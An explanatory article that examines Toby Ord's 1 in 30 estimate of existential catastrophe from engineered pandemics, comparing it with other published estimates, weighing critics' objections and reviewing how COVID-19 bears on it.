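# Toby Ord's 1 in 30 estimate of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics

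## What the 1 in 30 estimate says, and how it compares with other estimates

In *The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity* (March 2020), Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford University, surveys the ways humanity could lose its future, from asteroid strikes to artificial intelligence, and estimates the probability of each. He puts the risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the next hundred years. An engineered pandemic starts from a pathogen that people have deliberately altered or built, whether it escapes by accident or someone releases it on purpose. A pandemic is natural if nobody engineered the pathogen, even if farming, cities and air travel helped it arise or spread.

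The 1 in 30 is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which Ord defines as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This includes extinction, a worldwide collapse of civilisation from which humanity never rebuilds, and a dystopia whose conditions people can never escape. A pandemic that killed half of humanity would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt. The breadth of this definition is easy to overlook. In *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), one of Ord's interviewers described his figure for natural pandemics as a chance of "causing extinction", which is narrower than what he estimated.

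The figures come from Table 6.1 of the book, which 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* reproduces. (80,000 Hours is a careers-advice organisation, and Ord has been one of its trustees.)

| Danger | Ord's rough odds over a hundred years | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
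| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other damage to the environment | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| **All human-made dangers** | 1 in 6 | 17% |
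| **All natural dangers** | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| **Everything together** | 1 in 6 | 17% |

Engineered pandemics account for about a fifth of Ord's total risk, and among the named dangers only unaligned AI ranks higher. Ord also puts unforeseen risks at 1 in 30. That estimate has to be almost pure judgement, because nobody can have specific evidence about a danger nobody has thought of, and this suggests that the other large estimates in his table also rely heavily on judgement.

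### How to read the number

Ord's 1 in 30 is a credence, meaning a degree of belief stated as a probability. It is not based on a record of comparable centuries in which one in thirty ended in existential catastrophe. Someone could hold this credence because they are sure the risk is about 1 in 30, or because they think the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 15 or close to zero.

Ord asks readers not to take his figures as precise or completely objective. He writes, "Their purpose is to show the right order of magnitude" (a factor of ten). In the table's caption, he adds that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For engineered pandemics, that means anything from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 10.

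In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird (2020) found this margin surprisingly narrow. He suggested, jokingly, that the numbers could perhaps easily be off by a factor of 3, and could even be off by a factor of 10 to 50. More seriously, he argued that even the order of magnitude may remain in doubt after a decade of research, at least for risks that lack the kind of data and models astronomers have for asteroids. He also noted that a risk that already looks large can't be much larger, but could be smaller by any amount. Ord's 1 in 30 could be a hundred times too high, which would make the risk 1 in 3,000, but it could not be a hundred times too low, because the probability would exceed 1.

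A commenter under Aird's post, who had not read the book, replied that the factor of three comes from rounding. If Ord rounds to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale, the halfway point between two neighbouring powers is √10, or about 3.16, times the lower one. An estimate that is off by more than that would have rounded to a different power. On this reading, "the right order of magnitude" and "within a factor of 3" both mean that Ord doubts new information would move his estimate further than that.

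This works for the entries of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, but not for 1 in 30, which is almost exactly halfway between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 on a logarithmic scale. Ord must have used finer steps for the larger risks. The reply also explains only what the margin means, not whether anyone can justify one so narrow. The same commenter conceded that nobody can check Ord's calibration on events so few and so far away.

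The estimate covers the hundred years from the time of writing, so it runs to about 2120, though critics often shorten this to "by 2100". It is slightly older than the book's publication date. In *The Precipice Revisited*, an essay written almost four years after publication, Ord points out that he had to finalise the text long before it appeared, and he counts about five years of change since. A catastrophe with delayed effects falls within the period if recovery becomes impossible before the period ends. A plague that caused civilisation to collapse in 2110 would count even if the last survivors died generations later, provided recovery had become impossible by 2120.

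Ord's figures also assume that governments and researchers will recognise the dangers and act on them, so 1 in 30 understates the risk he would expect if nothing were done. His total for all existential risks is 1 in 6, but he would put it at about 1 in 3 if humanity mostly ignored the dangers. If the pandemic estimate scaled in the same way, it would be about 1 in 15.

A yearly rate makes the estimate easier to compare with others. If the danger were the same every year, the yearly probability *p* would satisfy (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 29/30, which gives *p* ≈ 0.034%, or about 1 in 2,950. At that rate, the risk over the 80 years from 2020 to 2100 is about 2.7%, or 1 in 37, so the common mistake of applying the 1 in 30 estimate to the period ending in 2100 makes little difference. The constant rate is a simplification, because biotechnology and the defences against it will both change over the century.

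The contrast with natural pandemics is much larger. Ord's 1 in 30 is about 330 times his estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics, and it would still be about 37 times as large if both figures were off by a factor of three in the directions that shrink the gap. Ord's explanation to Wiblin and colleagues was, in short, that people can deliberately try to cause mass death, whereas evolution isn't directed at it.

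### What other estimators have said

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers to an informal questionnaire that participants filled in at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008, twelve years before Ord's book. For the biggest engineered pandemic before 2100, they gave a 30% chance of at least a million deaths, 10% for at least a billion, and 2% for human extinction. Their figure for extinction from all causes was 19%, close to Ord's 1 in 6. They put extinction from a natural pandemic at 0.05%, which makes the engineered risk 40 times the natural one, a much smaller ratio than Ord's. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they expected several cognitive biases to have affected the rest.

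*Existential risk and cost-effective biosecurity*, a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, uses different models to estimate the risk. One uses the 2% figure from the Oxford survey. Another, for biological warfare and terrorism, starts from the death tolls of past wars and attacks. These roughly follow a power law, in which events ten times larger are rarer by a constant factor, and the model extends that curve to an event big enough to end humanity. This gives a risk of 0.00019% a year, which Aird (2020) lists in a database of existential risk estimates. Over a century, that is about 1 in 5,300, roughly 175 times lower than Ord's estimate. Extending the curve so far beyond the data is speculative, and the record of past attacks doesn't cover pathogens that nobody could yet build.

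The lowest figures in Aird's database are roughly another hundred times lower. In a 2020 critique of *The Precipice*, James Fodor put extinction from engineered pandemics over the coming century at 0.0002%, or 1 in 500,000. He asked readers not to take the number very seriously, because he offered it to show how much his view differed from Ord's. Aird lists a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong as giving 0.0001% for synthetic biology.

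The largest organised attempt to estimate such risks is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which brought together specialists in particular risks and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events months or a few years ahead. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* reports that the two groups' median estimates for the period to 2100 ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100 for human extinction from biological causes, and from 4% to 10% for an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity. The superforecasters tended to give lower numbers than the specialists. The extinction range covers biological risks generally, so some of its width may come from the mix of questions.

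In *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, Grilo (2022) built his estimate in stages. He began with community predictions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, which implied about a 9.6% chance that synthetic biology kills more than a tenth of humanity this century and about a 0.86% chance that it kills more than 95%. He then estimated how likely the survivors would be to die out, relying largely on guesses by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez. He put this at 25% if more than 95% of people died but roads, power lines and the climate were intact. Multiplying 0.86% by 25% gives nearly all of his final extinction estimate of 0.22%. Grilo warns that the Metaculus predictions contradict each other in places (forecasters rated a near-total die-off from AI as more likely than one from any cause), and he does not call himself a forecaster.

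Snyder-Beattie also gave the most recent personal estimate from a specialist. In August 2025, when he led biosecurity grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy, he told Wiblin that he saw a 1% to 3% chance of a biological catastrophe that would threaten human survival. The episode's summary gives the period as "in our lifetimes". His figure includes the risk from mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes that scientists might build from mirror-image molecules and that immune systems might fail to recognise. According to an 80,000 Hours article updated in 2026, researchers estimate that the chance of extinction from a biological catastrophe in the next hundred years is above 1 in 10,000 and potentially as high as 1 in 100. Ord's range starts at 1 in 90, just above the highest of those estimates.

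| Estimator | Outcome | Period | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord (2020) | Existential catastrophe, engineered pandemics | 100 years | 3.3% (1 in 30) | Personal judgement after research for a book |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Extinction, biggest engineered pandemic | To 2100 | 2% | Median of an informal conference survey |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | A billion or more dead, same cause | To 2100 | 10% | Same survey |
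| Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) | Existential catastrophe, biological warfare or terrorism | One year | 0.00019% (about 0.019% a century) | Power law fitted to past death tolls |
| Fodor (2020) | Extinction, engineered pandemics | 100 years | 0.0002% | Product of guessed steps |
| Persuasion Tournament (2022) | Extinction, biological risks | To 2100 | 0.002% to 1% | Medians of superforecasters and specialists |
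| Persuasion Tournament (2022) | Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | To 2100 | 4% to 10% | Same tournament |
| Grilo | Extinction, synthetic biology | 21st century | 0.22% | Metaculus forecasts combined with guesses about survivors |
| Snyder-Beattie (2025) | Threat to human survival, any biological catastrophe | "Our lifetimes" | 1% to 3% | Personal judgement |

### How much of the spread is disagreement

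The estimates plainly differ in part because they cover outcomes of different severity. The participants in Oxford gave a billion deaths five times the probability of extinction, and in Grilo's calculation the death of a tenth of humanity is more than 40 times as likely as the death of everyone. So when one person quotes 10% and another 0.2%, they may hold the same view and be answering different questions. A forecast of an engineered pandemic that kills 1% of humanity is very weak evidence for or against Ord's 1 in 30.

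The effect of counting existential catastrophe rather than extinction is harder to quantify. Existential catastrophe includes more outcomes than extinction, so Ord's estimate should be higher than an extinction estimate from someone who otherwise agrees with him. How much higher depends on how likely a ruined civilisation would be never to recover, and Ord argues in the book that survivors would probably rebuild. The broader definition might therefore explain a factor of about two, but it cannot plausibly explain the factor of 15 between Ord and Grilo. Reaching 1 in 30 from extinction alone, using Grilo's 25%, would require a 13% chance that engineered disease kills more than 95% of humanity this century, whereas the Metaculus forecasters implied a chance below 1%.

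Pamlin and Armstrong's figure is easier to compare with Ord's, because they estimated almost the same thing: a collapse without recovery, or the end of all human life, within a hundred years. Aird took their 0.0001% from a review without reading the report itself. But even if the report's actual figure were a hundred times higher, it would still be about 300 times below Ord's, a gap too large for differences in definition to explain.

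Even when the outcomes are roughly matched, the estimates range from about 3% down to a few in a million. The high ones are direct judgements by people who study catastrophe professionally, while the low ones mostly come from multiplying steps together or extending a historical curve. Snyder-Beattie has produced both kinds. The model he published with Millett in 2017 implies about 0.02% a century, and eight years later his personal estimate was 1% to 3% for a lifetime. Mirror bacteria and a broader range of causes explain part of the rise. But he and Millett offered the 2017 numbers as rough and conservative, to show that biosecurity would be worth paying for even if the risk were small, and not as a statement of what they believed. If a lifetime means fifty years, his later estimate is 0.02% to 0.06% a year, which puts Ord's 0.034% near the middle.

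That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Aird cautions that many of the estimators in his database had probably seen one another's numbers or talked at length. 80,000 Hours adds that people who choose to study these dangers are likely to be the ones who rate them highly, and the tournament recruited its specialists from people who study them. But people in the field still disagree. William MacAskill, who co-founded the effective altruism movement with Ord, puts the risk of extinction this century from all causes at around 1%, less than a third of what Ord assigns to engineered pandemics alone.

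## Ord's argument and the objections to each step

Ord never sets out his case as a list, but his chapter on pandemics and the interviews he gave when the book came out rest on four premises:

1. Natural pandemics are a small existential risk, because humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries of them.
2. That long survival is no evidence about engineered pathogens, because people can aim at mass death and evolution doesn't.
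3. Biotechnology is spreading from a few experts to many people, and the larger that group grows, the likelier it is to include someone who wants to kill everyone.
4. The safeguards are weak.

### 1. Humanity's long survival

Suppose natural causes had a 1% chance of wiping out humanity each century. The chance of lasting 2,000 centuries would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion. Humanity has lasted that long, so the true risk is almost certainly far below 1%. The argument covers undiscovered natural hazards as well as known ones.

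Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) quantify this in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. If the yearly extinction rate is a constant μ, the probability of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). At a rate of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be one in a million, so they treat higher rates as ruled out. At a rate of 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower than that. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers this second bound to 1 in 870,000. Per century, the three bounds are roughly 1 in 140, 1 in 870 and 1 in 8,700. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for all natural dangers is close to the strictest bound, so it depends on the record of earlier human species as well as our own.

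The obvious objection is survivorship bias, since only a species that has survived long enough to study its past can ask how long it has lasted. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the step from early humans to people capable of such study. If that step can happen early by luck, the bias is small, because in a high-risk world the few species that developed science would mostly have done so quickly and would look back on a short history. In the simplest model, the bounds change by less than a factor of two. The bias becomes severe only if science takes a nearly fixed 200,000 years to appear. The researchers find that implausible, partly because signs of modern behaviour appear in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe.

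A more serious problem for pandemics is that the argument works only for risks that have stayed constant or fallen. In *To understand pandemics, it is important to consider history's worst-case scenarios*, an edited extract from the book, Ord doubts that pandemics qualify. The human population is a thousand times larger than it was for most of history, farms crowd animals together near people, and aircraft carry infections between continents. But medicine, sanitation, and public health agencies now offer protection, and some people live in very isolated places. Ord can't tell which set of changes has the larger effect. He still thinks the record is some evidence that the risk is low, because it would have to be at least twenty times higher than in the past to reach 1% a century. He expects most of the remaining danger to come from unrecoverable collapse, not extinction.

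The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, replies that Ord then gives no argument for his figure of 1 in 10,000. Probabilities can be far smaller than that, and conceding that extinction is unlikely doesn't show how likely collapse is. This seems right. Civilisation has existed for only a small part of those 2,000 centuries, so the survival of the species is poor evidence about the risk of collapse. Ord's evidence on collapse is that the Black Death killed between a quarter and half of Europeans without bringing down civilisation across the continent, which suggests that the risk is low but not how low. This matters little for engineered pandemics, because Ord's 1 in 30 could still hold if the natural risk were a thousand times smaller than he thinks.

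### 2. People can aim at mass death

Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and killing the host usually hinders that. People who alter a pathogen can deliberately aim to make it deadlier. When Arden Koehler pressed him, Ord conceded to Wiblin and colleagues that humanity's record of survival might be slightly reassuring even about engineered pandemics, since whatever made humans resilient to past disasters could help with new ones.

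Ord described three routes to an engineered pandemic. One is an accident in research meant to fight disease, such as gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more transmissible, more deadly or harder to treat so that they can understand it. In 2012 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier published an experiment that produced a strain of bird flu able to pass between mammals. Ord thinks a pandemic pathogen will eventually escape from a top-security laboratory, and he cites a British site that leaked foot-and-mouth virus in 2007 and did so again two weeks after regaining its licence. Yet he told Wiblin and colleagues that accidents add little to his estimate, because the enhanced strains are only somewhat worse than the wild ones and would still be very unlikely to kill everyone.

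Thorstad finds no support for 1 in 30 in the chapter's pages on laboratories. He points out that a thousand-page report on gain-of-function research, commissioned by the US government, modelled no outcome worse than 80 million deaths. This is a fair criticism of the chapter, but it gives almost no reason to lower the estimate, since Ord doesn't think much of the risk comes from accidents either.

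State weapons programmes are the second route. The Soviet Union ran the largest, with 9,000 scientists in more than a dozen secret laboratories and, reportedly, over 20 tons of smallpox. Thorstad accuses Ord of listing frightening facts about the programme without saying what it achieved. He quotes a bioweapons expert who concluded that the Soviets "really didn't get that far" and never had a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Ord acknowledges that there is no evidence anyone in the programme tried to build something that threatened all of humanity, but suggests that deterrence could lead a state to try.

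James Fodor, whose 2020 critique gave one of the lowest estimates of the risk, doubts that deterrence would work. A state can prove it has nuclear weapons by testing one, but to prove it has a new pathogen, it would have to reveal enough for other countries to start work on a defence. States also have a reason for restraint because they don't want to infect their own people, a point Koehler raised with Ord.

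The third route is a small group that wants to kill everyone. Ord observed that armies have more will to destroy than researchers but fewer resources, and that such groups have more will and fewer resources still. He considers these groups perhaps the least likely source of catastrophe at present because they are so weak. But when Koehler asked whether they account for more of the 1 in 30 than states do, Ord guessed that they do over the whole century. That guess makes sense only if small groups become much more capable, so the next premise matters most.

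Fodor argues that it is hard to design a pathogen to be destructive because its traits are tied together, so changing one tends to change others, often in ways that make the pathogen less useful to an attacker. None of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's strain through the air died, although the natural strain had killed an estimated 60% of the people known to have caught it. An attacker may therefore know which properties they want without knowing how to produce them. Fodor's point describes today's biology well, but Ord's estimate depends on what biologists will understand later in the century.

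### 3. More people gain the ability

The Human Genome Project took 13 years and $500 million to sequence one human genome. By the time Ord wrote, a laboratory could do it in an hour for under $1,000, and the price of making DNA to order had fallen a thousandfold in two decades. Two breakthroughs of the 2010s were CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, and gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population. Ord said in *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode named after his book, that university students were using both in science competitions within two years.

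To illustrate Ord's worry with invented numbers, suppose one person in ten million would kill everyone if they could. A group of 100 capable people then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including such a person. If the group grows to ten million, the chance is about 63%. The calculation assumes that skill and motive are unrelated, which is probably too pessimistic about today's experts. Wiblin suggested that people who become professors have passed through filters for psychological stability. Ord agreed, and the point supports his argument because wider access removes those filters.

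Ord's main evidence that the motive exists is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult active from 1984 to 1995. It had several thousand members, some of them trained in chemistry and biology. It killed more than 20 people in chemical attacks and tried but failed to make an anthrax weapon. Ord writes that the cult sought the destruction of humanity. Thorstad says research on the group clearly shows this is false. If Thorstad is right, Ord loses his best example of a capable organisation with the necessary motive, though one could still appear. Thorstad's more important objection is that motive was never what the argument lacked.

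Ord has to show that new technology will give such a group the means. Here he asks what will happen once enough people have the capability, but he doesn't argue that enough people will. The cult's failure with anthrax suggests that money and trained members were not sufficient in the 1990s. Thorstad also cites a study by Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who call it a myth that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks. They expect any real attack to use a poor strain and crude methods, and to kill far fewer people than in the usual scenarios.

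A commenter under Thorstad's essay replied that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than in 2023, and that nobody can have empirical evidence about 2085. The same objection applies to evidence from the Soviet programme, which used the science of its time. Another commenter thought evidence could still help. For instance, one could check whether laboratory accidents have become more common as sequencing has become cheaper. He added that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too. The 2085 reply weakens the case for a very low estimate but doesn't support a high one, because if today's biology can't settle the matter, it can't show that the risk is 3% rather than 0.03%.

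Fodor makes the related objection that wider access also means more people working on cures, and that far more research goes into preventing disease than causing it. Extra defenders make an attack less likely to succeed. Ord's argument about the growing pool of people with access covers only the chance that an attacker exists, which extra defenders don't reduce.

### 4. Weak safeguards

The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, had four employees in 2020 and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. It has no effective means of checking compliance, and the Soviet Union kept its programme going for years after signing. Companies that make custom DNA voluntarily screen orders for dangerous sequences, but Ord reports that the screening is imperfect and covers only about 80% of orders.

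Thorstad accepts most of this but objects that weak safeguards explain how we might fail to prevent a catastrophe, not whether anyone could cause one. The treaty is also only one layer of protection. Even if nobody prevented an attack, it would still have to overcome quarantines, isolation and medicine almost everywhere to end humanity.

### Fodor's five conditions

Fodor lists five things that must all happen for an engineered pandemic to cause extinction, and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

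| Condition | Probability | Fodor's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A pathogen capable of causing extinction is biologically possible | 1% | Even a 90% death rate would leave hundreds of millions alive |
| People become able to engineer it within a century | 10% | Biologists understand too little to choose a pathogen's traits freely |
| Someone makes and releases it | 20% | Few want to, and the necessary testing would attract attention |
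| Public health measures fail in all major countries | 10% | Success in one country would probably prevent extinction |
| Medicine fails to respond in time | 10% | Defensive research gets far more effort |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives Fodor's estimate of 1 in 500,000, about 17,000 times lower than Ord's. They would have to average about 51% to produce 1 in 30. Anyone who accepts Fodor's 1% for the first condition cannot reach Ord's figure, even if the other four were certain, so the largest disagreement is over whether such a pathogen can exist.

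Fodor's result depends heavily on how he turns words into numbers. He reads "very unlikely" as 1%, "unlikely" as 10% and "slightly less unlikely" as 20%. With 10%, 30% and 40% instead, the same verbal judgements give about 1 in 930. One commenter who liked the approach warned that it can miss scenarios that reach the same end by different or unpredictable paths. The conditions are also hard to separate. A pathogen designed to kill everyone would probably be one that ordinary countermeasures struggle to stop, so 10% for each of the last two conditions looks low. Fodor counts only extinction, whereas Ord also includes unrecoverable collapse.

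### From the premises to 1 in 30

Fodor's numbers are guesses, but readers can see and change them. Ord gives no comparable inputs for his estimate. His four premises could all be true whether the risk is 1 in 30 or 1 in 3,000. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he doesn't expect readers to feel "compelled to these numbers". He said he included them because readers would want to know what he thought, and because calling a risk "serious" without a figure could mean almost anything.

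Ord also deliberately left some of what he thinks out of the book. When Wiblin asked how much he had had to hold back about the worst possibilities, Ord answered, "Quite a lot." He held back because some of the relevant facts are information hazards, meaning true information whose spread could enable harm. The most convincing rebuttal to a sceptic who argues that no pathogen could kill everyone might be instructions for making one. Ord's silence is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking his figure, because they can't tell whether his unpublished case is strong or weak. Ord recognised this, and said that people shouldn't simply trust anyone who claims to have heard frightening things.

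Outsiders can at least look at what other informed people believe. Some specialists in the 2022 Persuasion Tournament presumably know much of what Ord left out, but the highest group median for extinction from biological causes was only 1%.

### Whether ranking inflates the estimate

When someone estimates many risks with large errors and then ranks them, the top estimates tend to be too high, even if the person is honest and well informed. This is called the optimizer's curse, and it happens because the risks they overestimated tend to rise in the ranking. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated the effect for existential risks in June 2026.

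The simulation draws 100 threats whose true probabilities follow a power law, starting at 1 in 10 million, so that large risks are much rarer than small ones. It then multiplies each probability by a random error to produce an estimate, and about two-thirds of the estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth. Over thousands of runs, the top-ranked threat typically had an estimated probability of about 1 in 100 and a true probability of around 1 in a million. The median overestimate was more than 50,000-fold.

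Most of titotal's overestimate comes directly from the assumed errors. The largest of 100 random draws usually falls about two and a half standard deviations above the average. With a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, that is a factor of 100,000. If there are only ten threats, the overestimate falls to a factor of about 1,000.

A commenter called dan.pandori objected that the true risks in the model mostly fell within two orders of magnitude, while the errors spanned eight. titotal reran the model with more varied risks and smaller errors, and still got a median overestimate of over 100-fold. Expert disagreement gives some support for assuming large errors. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, also by titotal, shows a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Another commenter,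 Jack_S, pointed out that the model practically excludes large risks from the start and never lets anyone correct an estimate in light of evidence. Jim Buhler added that correcting for the curse requires some prior idea of how big such risks usually are, and it isn't clear that anyone has one.

The 50,000-fold figure also applies to the top-ranked threat, which for Ord is AI. Bertrand Russell wrote to Einstein about extinction from biological warfare in 1955, so engineered pandemics did not first attract attention through a ranking. Ord may also have already lowered his estimates to allow for his own uncertainty.

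The noisier Ord's estimates are, the more the curse could matter. If his factor of three is one standard deviation, the largest of ten such errors would typically be about fivefold, which would lower 1 in 30 to roughly 1 in 160. With the factor of 10 to 50 that Aird jokingly proposed, the largest error would typically be about 35-fold to 400-fold, and the estimate could fall to between roughly 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 12,000. These are rough upper figures, because real differences between the risks would weaken the effect.

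## COVID-19 and Ord's 2024 review

Ord finished writing *The Precipice* before COVID-19 appeared in late 2019, so he could not take the biggest pandemic in a century into account in his 1 in 30 estimate. The book came out in Britain on 5 March 2020 and in the United States on 24 March, just as the pandemic was hitting both countries hard. Ord says that since then, people have most often asked him how the risks have changed.

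### What Ord said during the pandemic

On 6 March 2020 the Guardian published an extract from the book, *Why we need worst-case thinking to prevent pandemics*. Ord's employer, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described it as being about COVID-19 in the context of earlier pandemics and about the existential risk from biotechnology. Wiblin and colleagues report that the extract was the most-read article in the Guardian's US edition on the day of the book's launch.

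Interviewers and reviewers emphasized the book's timing. Wiblin told his listeners that the episode was coming out during "a moment of serious panic about COVID-19" and suggested they might skip to the part on biological threats. Raines (2020) began *How to avoid extinction*, a review for the think tank Chatham House, by calling lockdown either a very good or a very bad time to read the book. Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* described the lack of preparation for COVID-19 as a bad sign for a future with greater dangers.

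Ord told Axios in March 2020 that COVID-19 was not a plausible existential threat and did not compare with the plague or the 1918 flu. He was worried about the poor response. People learn by trial and error, he said, and stop paying for defences once they forget the last disaster. Gronlund (2020) asked him in *Toby Ord*, a short interview for the Future of Life Institute, what the world should do before the next pandemic. He recommended much earlier action and heavy investment in disease surveillance, including new sequencing methods that would also help against engineered pathogens.

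Ord made more detailed requests to the British government in *Three lines of defence*, his written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry. He proposed eight risk units inside government departments, a deputy national security adviser for extreme risks and an independent institute to check their work, at a total cost of £8.26 million a year. One unit, with six officials and a budget of £514,000, would cover both biological weapons and natural outbreaks and press for screening of DNA orders. An annex by two Cambridge researchers showed how badly the existing system had done. The government had said in its latest national risk register that emerging infectious diseases could cause up to 100 deaths, and it had not considered a lockdown in its plan for pandemic influenza.

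In *Future Proof*, Ord, Mercer and colleagues (June 2021) compared the moment with 1945, when Britain rebuilt its institutions after the war. They put the cost of COVID-19 to Britain at over £300 billion in 2020 alone and argued that tens of millions would buy a great deal of protection. Their recommendations, summarised in Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021), included government chief risk officers, a fixed share of GDP for extreme risks and a global treaty. Ord also worried that governments would prepare only for a repeat of COVID-19, and said, "We need to look beyond the next coronavirus" (quoted in UnHerd, 2021).

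### Why COVID-19 is weak evidence about engineered pandemics

COVID-19 gives little reason to revise an estimate of the existential risk from engineered pandemics. Someone who puts that risk at 1 in 30 and someone who puts it at 1 in 3,000 disagree about how likely people are to build and release a pathogen that could end civilisation. They can still agree about how often a virus like the one behind COVID-19 will spread around the world, so neither should have been more surprised than the other when it happened.

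COVID-19's low death rate is also weak evidence about the risk from engineered pandemics. Ord puts the deaths at more than 25 million, or about 0.3% of humanity, while the 1918 flu killed 3% to 6%. Even if the COVID-19 virus escaped from a laboratory doing well-meaning research, we could infer little from its death rate about a pathogen designed to kill everyone.

Thorstad doubts that anyone believes 10,000 random re-runs of COVID-19 would produce even one existential catastrophe. He was criticising Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics, not the 1 in 30 for engineered ones. A commenter called Steven replied that the right sample is 10,000 natural pandemics of every kind. COVID-19 killed far fewer than 5% of the people it infected, and Steven's question was how many of the 10,000 would kill more than half, or more than 90%. Another commenter agreed, but took Thorstad's complaint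 to be that Ord hadn't addressed this.

Steven is right about the sample. The diseases that Europeans carried to the Americas may have killed as much as 90% of the local population, so COVID-19 is far from the worst natural pandemic. Thorstad's comparison also treats a risk per century as a risk per pandemic. If a century brings four pandemics, Ord's estimate for natural pandemics implies that about 1 in 40,000 of them would be an existential catastrophe. But even Steven's sample is the wrong one for judging the 1 in 30 estimate, because it leaves out pathogens that people might engineer.

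COVID-19 is better evidence about defences, which matter against any pathogen. The virus reached almost everywhere, which suggests that Fodor's estimate of a 10% chance that public health measures fail in all major countries is too low. But Thorstad cites an estimate that simple measures in Wuhan and the surrounding province cut cases by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020. People would also accept far stricter measures against a disease that killed half of those it infected, so the response to COVID-19 is only a rough guide to how the world would cope with a much deadlier disease.

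### The lessons Ord drew in 2024

Ord reviewed his estimates in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave at an effective altruism conference on 4 February 2024. When discussing climate change, he distinguished two reasons for revising an estimate. People may have changed the risk, or new evidence may show that it was always higher or lower than it seemed. His lessons from COVID-19 include reasons of both kinds.

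Ord had written in *The Precipice* that a clear and present danger, such as an asteroid on course for Earth, would unite humanity. He now thinks that such unity lasts a few months before people divide along the usual national and political lines. He had also thought very highly of the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but he says they did not live up to his opinion of them. One hypothesis he has heard is that they could have managed such a crisis a generation ago but lost the skills through lack of use.

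This is evidence that the risk was higher than Ord thought, because his 1 in 30 already allowed for a serious response. But it should not change his estimate much. Judging by his total risk estimate, he would only about double the figure if humanity mostly ignored the danger.

COVID-19 also served as a warning. Most people can now imagine a disaster that upends daily life for years, which hardly anyone could in 2019, and this ought to lower the risk by making people prepare. Biosecurity specialists expected a burst of spending followed by neglect, and their main plan was to ensure that the money didn't go only towards preparing for another coronavirus. But the burst never came, and Ord calls spending on defence against future pandemics disappointingly weak in Britain and even worse in the United States.

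This is worse than his 2020 explanation suggests. If forgetting were the main problem, we would expect governments to have spent heavily while the memory was fresh. The situation may have worsened since he spoke. In July 2026 the virologist Felicia Goodrum said that the world was less prepared for a pandemic than in 2019, according to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR.

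The clearest good news from COVID-19 was how quickly vaccines were developed. Vaccines had typically taken decades to develop, and experts expected this one to take at least a couple of years, but several completely different ones were ready within a year. That speed lowers the risk from any pandemic slow enough for people to survive until a vaccine is ready. It helps less against a pathogen designed to resist vaccines, which scientists in the Soviet weapons programme tried to make.

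### A possible laboratory origin

Ord said that a laboratory escape had "very plausibly" caused the pandemic and that credible investigations were about evenly split. That does not describe scientific opinion in 2026 well. In June 2025, after three years of work, an advisory group of 27 experts reported to the World Health Organization that the weight of the available evidence suggests the virus spread to people from animals. The group found no scientific evidence that anyone had deliberately manipulated the virus in a laboratory, according to a University of Nebraska Medical Center (2025) article by virologists whose own research is part of the dispute.

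The main evidence for an animal origin is geographical. Two studies in *Science* in 2022 found that the earliest known cases clustered around a market in Wuhan, and a 2024 study in *Cell* placed the virus and animals that could catch it in the same part of that market. Michael Worobey, one of the researchers, put the odds that this was a coincidence at 1 in 10,000, according to Michigan Public.

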